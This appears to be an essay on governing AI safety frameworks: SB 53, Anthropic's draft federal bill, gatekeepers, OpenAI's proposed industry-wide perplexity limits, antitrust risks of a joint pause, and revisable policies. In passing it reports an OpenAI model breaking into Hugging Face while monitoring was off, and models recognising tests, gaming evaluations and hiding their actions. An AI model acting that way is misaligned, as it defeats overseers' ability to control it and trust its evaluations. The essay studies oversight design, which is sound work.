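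These duties also apply only to the document a company uses to comply. Anthropic uses a separate framework to comply with SB 53, so California's rule on justifying changes may not cover the more ambitious promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic explains changes to that policy anyway, but its 2024 changelog left out the wider competitor exception.

Explaining a change to a safety framework doesn't prevent it, and skilled writers can justify almost any change. Requiring the company to publish its reasons some weeks before a change takes effect would help more, because employees, customers and regulators could object while the company could still reverse the decision.

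### A gatekeeper with a sanction

Browser makers can reject a careless certificate authority, and INPO's evaluations affect what nuclear operators pay for insurance. The nearest equivalent for AI is the European Commission, which can restrict a model's sale in the EU and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation of SB 53. That is a small sum for companies that spend billions on computing power, but a public finding that a company had broken its own safety rules might cost it more.

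In October 2026, Congress faced a choice between the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, and Anthropic's draft. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk, and no other agency could suspend one. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control, and it had to involve either more than $1 billion in damage or death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

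Google stopped accepting new Entrust certificates in Chrome because of Entrust's long record of compliance failures. Under Anthropic's draft bill, a similar record of broken safety commitments would not have been enough to stop a release. The draft would also have overridden some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Mowshowitz considered it stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, but he thought that overriding state laws kept it from being clearly better than no bill at all. Anthropic has promised to revise that part of the draft.

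If the law enforces only what a company has written for itself, the company can avoid penalties by promising less. Isman's simulations for the FSC suggest that a standard can demand a good deal more before departures outweigh the gains. Departures are less likely under a law, because an AI company that wants to sell in California can't opt out of it the way a forest company can give up a label. A legal minimum for the content of frameworks would therefore do more than higher fines for breaking them.

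The strongest reason for caution about gatekeepers is that they may use their power for other purposes. A government with the power to stop dangerous models could also use it against a company it dislikes. The requirement to go to court in Anthropic's draft would protect against that, but the port inspectors' approach may be a better compromise, because the ship stays in port while the owner appeals. Large cloud companies could also act as gatekeepers by refusing to run a model that had failed a safety review, but several of them have invested in the AI companies and earn money from selling them computing.

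### OpenAI's and Anthropic's proposals for shared limits

All five protections constrain one company at a time, so none addresses Anthropic's complaint that a careful company loses ground to careless ones. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested remedying this with limits for the whole industry, using perplexity as a shared measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*).

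Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. If the model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, and a lower figure means better predictions. Researchers often use the logarithm of this number, called the loss:

perplexity = *e*^loss

Under Pachocki's proposal, every company would adopt the same limits, and no company would pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough to reach a particular milestone.

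OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman then called on AI companies to agree on such limits, with safeguards in place before each step up, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They argued, much as Anthropic had in February, that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI wants the first check to concern how well people can monitor a model, but has not specified the threshold or how to pass it.

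Anthropic replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. But he argued that a limit based on loss would miss much of what makes a model capable, would be easy for companies to game, and would encourage them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to write code or solve scientific problems. Loss measures only the model that comes out of the first stage, so a company that had reached the limit could keep its loss steady and still make the finished model much more capable.

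Companies that try to match their rivals' caution have to guess how careful those rivals are, and a published figure, even an imperfect one, would leave less room for wishful guesses. But perplexity measures ability, not danger, so two companies at the same limit could have very different safeguards. Most of the safety would come from the milestones, which the companies have yet to define. A company that adopts a limit on its own can also drop it, unless its rules make that difficult.

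#### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

Whether companies adopt a limit separately or by agreement may also matter legally. In antitrust cases, American courts are suspicious of competitors who agree to produce less, and a good cause is not a reliable defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was unreasonable.

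Voting on a technical standard can also break the law. Before a 1980 vote on an American electrical code, steel producers recruited 230 people to join the association responsible for it and vote against allowing plastic pipes for electrical wiring. They won by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that the producers were not immune from antitrust liability. If large AI companies set a limit that was easy for them to meet but hard for a new competitor, they could face a similar complaint.

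The antitrust risk depends on what the companies do. Publishing their own loss figures and sharing safety research do not restrict anyone's output. Two companies that each adopt a limit after reading the other's public proposal face less legal risk than two that negotiate one in private, though a court might still infer an agreement from their conduct. A limit set by law would largely remove this risk, and Amodei wants legislation to include speed limits on AI that builds more capable AI. Until such a law exists, antitrust is a real obstacle to a joint pause, but it gives companies little reason to withhold their safety practices. Even an untested allegation can seriously damage a voluntary group, as it did the Net-Zero Banking Alliance.

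### Where AI differs from older standards

The lessons from voluntary standards for fisheries, forests and websites may not fully apply to AI. AI has few leading developers, its risks change quickly, there is no settled measure of safety, and the worst harms may be too large to learn from.

A small number of AI developers should find it easier to police one another, as INPO's 22 members do. But most American utilities had local monopolies when they founded INPO, so they could share their failures without losing customers, whereas AI companies compete for the same customers and researchers. Voting is also less useful in a small group. If five companies needed a two-thirds majority to change a common standard, any two could block every improvement. A leading AI company's customers might depend on it so heavily that nobody would believe a threat to shut down all its models. A gatekeeper could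 instead block only new models, much as Chrome rejected Entrust's new certificates but kept accepting the old ones.

The speed of change counts against rules that take years to revise. In *Repurposing the Wheel*, Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues (2023) drew lessons for AI from banking, medical devices and other fields. They heard that American workplace safety rules can take 10 to 12 years to make, and that cyber security standards need regular small updates because threats keep changing. A company's assumptions can also become outdated quickly. Constantin reports that in 2026 OpenAI's new monitoring was not running on the model that broke into Hugging Face, because the company had underestimated what the model could do. These examples strengthen the case for expiry dates and frequent outside review, and weaken the case for requiring supermajorities to change technical details.

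The lack of a repeatable measure is a more fundamental problem. In Gujarat, an engineering college could repeat a pollution reading within weeks. When METR assessed AI research at Anthropic, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it. Models can also recognise tests and behave differently in them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that disclosure works for simple systems whose makers keep them secret, but is no longer enough when a model can game its own evaluation. It rates voluntary commitments by AI companies as the weakest institutional design of the six arrangements it compares. The ratings are one person's judgement, and the paper says its sample can't show whether oversight fails because the models are too capable or because the institutions are poorly designed.

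If nobody can measure safety directly, it makes sense to rely more on commitments about procedure, such as who must approve a release and whether reviewers see the full report. Responsible Care shows the limits of this approach, since chemical companies could carry out every required activity and still pollute as before.

The size of the possible harm weakens the lessons about reputation and liability the most. A rating agency loses business after defaults, INPO began after Three Mile Island, and French courts punished a ship inspector after the *Erika* sank. An AI catastrophe could leave nobody able to apply such lessons. This strengthens the case for protections that work before a release, and for investigating small failures as if they were large ones. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI paused about two weeks of training and made the monitoring compulsory for its most capable training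 runs. But small failures are useful only if they resemble the large ones, and a model that can hide what it is doing may give no such warning.

### The case for keeping frameworks easy to revise

The strongest argument against protecting a framework's text is that much of the text will turn out to be wrong. By August 2026 OpenAI had concluded that its framework, most of which dated from 2023, no longer suited the systems it was building. Anthropic found that fixed lists of controls for future models were too rigid. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to prepare structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, and OpenAI expects its first guidelines for these documents to change as it learns.

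Rules that are hard to remove may also discourage companies from adopting them. Suppose a safeguard costs a company 2 a year and has a 30% chance of working, and a working safeguard is worth 5 a year. Over four years, a working safeguard brings a net gain of 12. If the company can drop a useless one after a year, it loses only 2, and the expected result is 0.3 × 12 − 0.7 × 2 = 2.2. If it has to keep a useless one for all four years, it loses 8, and the expected result is 0.3 × 12 − 0.7 × 8 = −2. The company would therefore try the safeguard only if it could drop it early.

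Another argument is about honesty. Williams and Freund would rather a company openly drop a promise than leave in place one it won't keep. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account by someone involved in Anthropic's policy, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if rivals did not make similar ones. On this view, people who thought the policy was binding had misunderstood it.

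These arguments are convincing for tests, thresholds and technical measures, which companies should be able to correct within days. They are much weaker for the promise not to release a model that the company considers too dangerous, because no discovery about testing makes that promise obsolete. The safeguard example also includes only the company's own gains and losses, while most of the harm from a bad decision would fall on other people.

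A company could let management change its safety framework quickly while making it hard for a weakened rule to become permanent. For example, management could relax any rule immediately if it published its reasons the same day. The old rule would return after 90 days unless an independent trust, advised by an outside reviewer, confirmed the change. If the old rule was flawed, replacing it would require little more than some extra paperwork. If the real reason for the change was a competitor's new model, the trustees, who would own no shares in the company, would have to agree that this reason was good enough. They would still depend on the company for much of their information, so the arrangement would work only if the reviewer could see the unredacted evidence.
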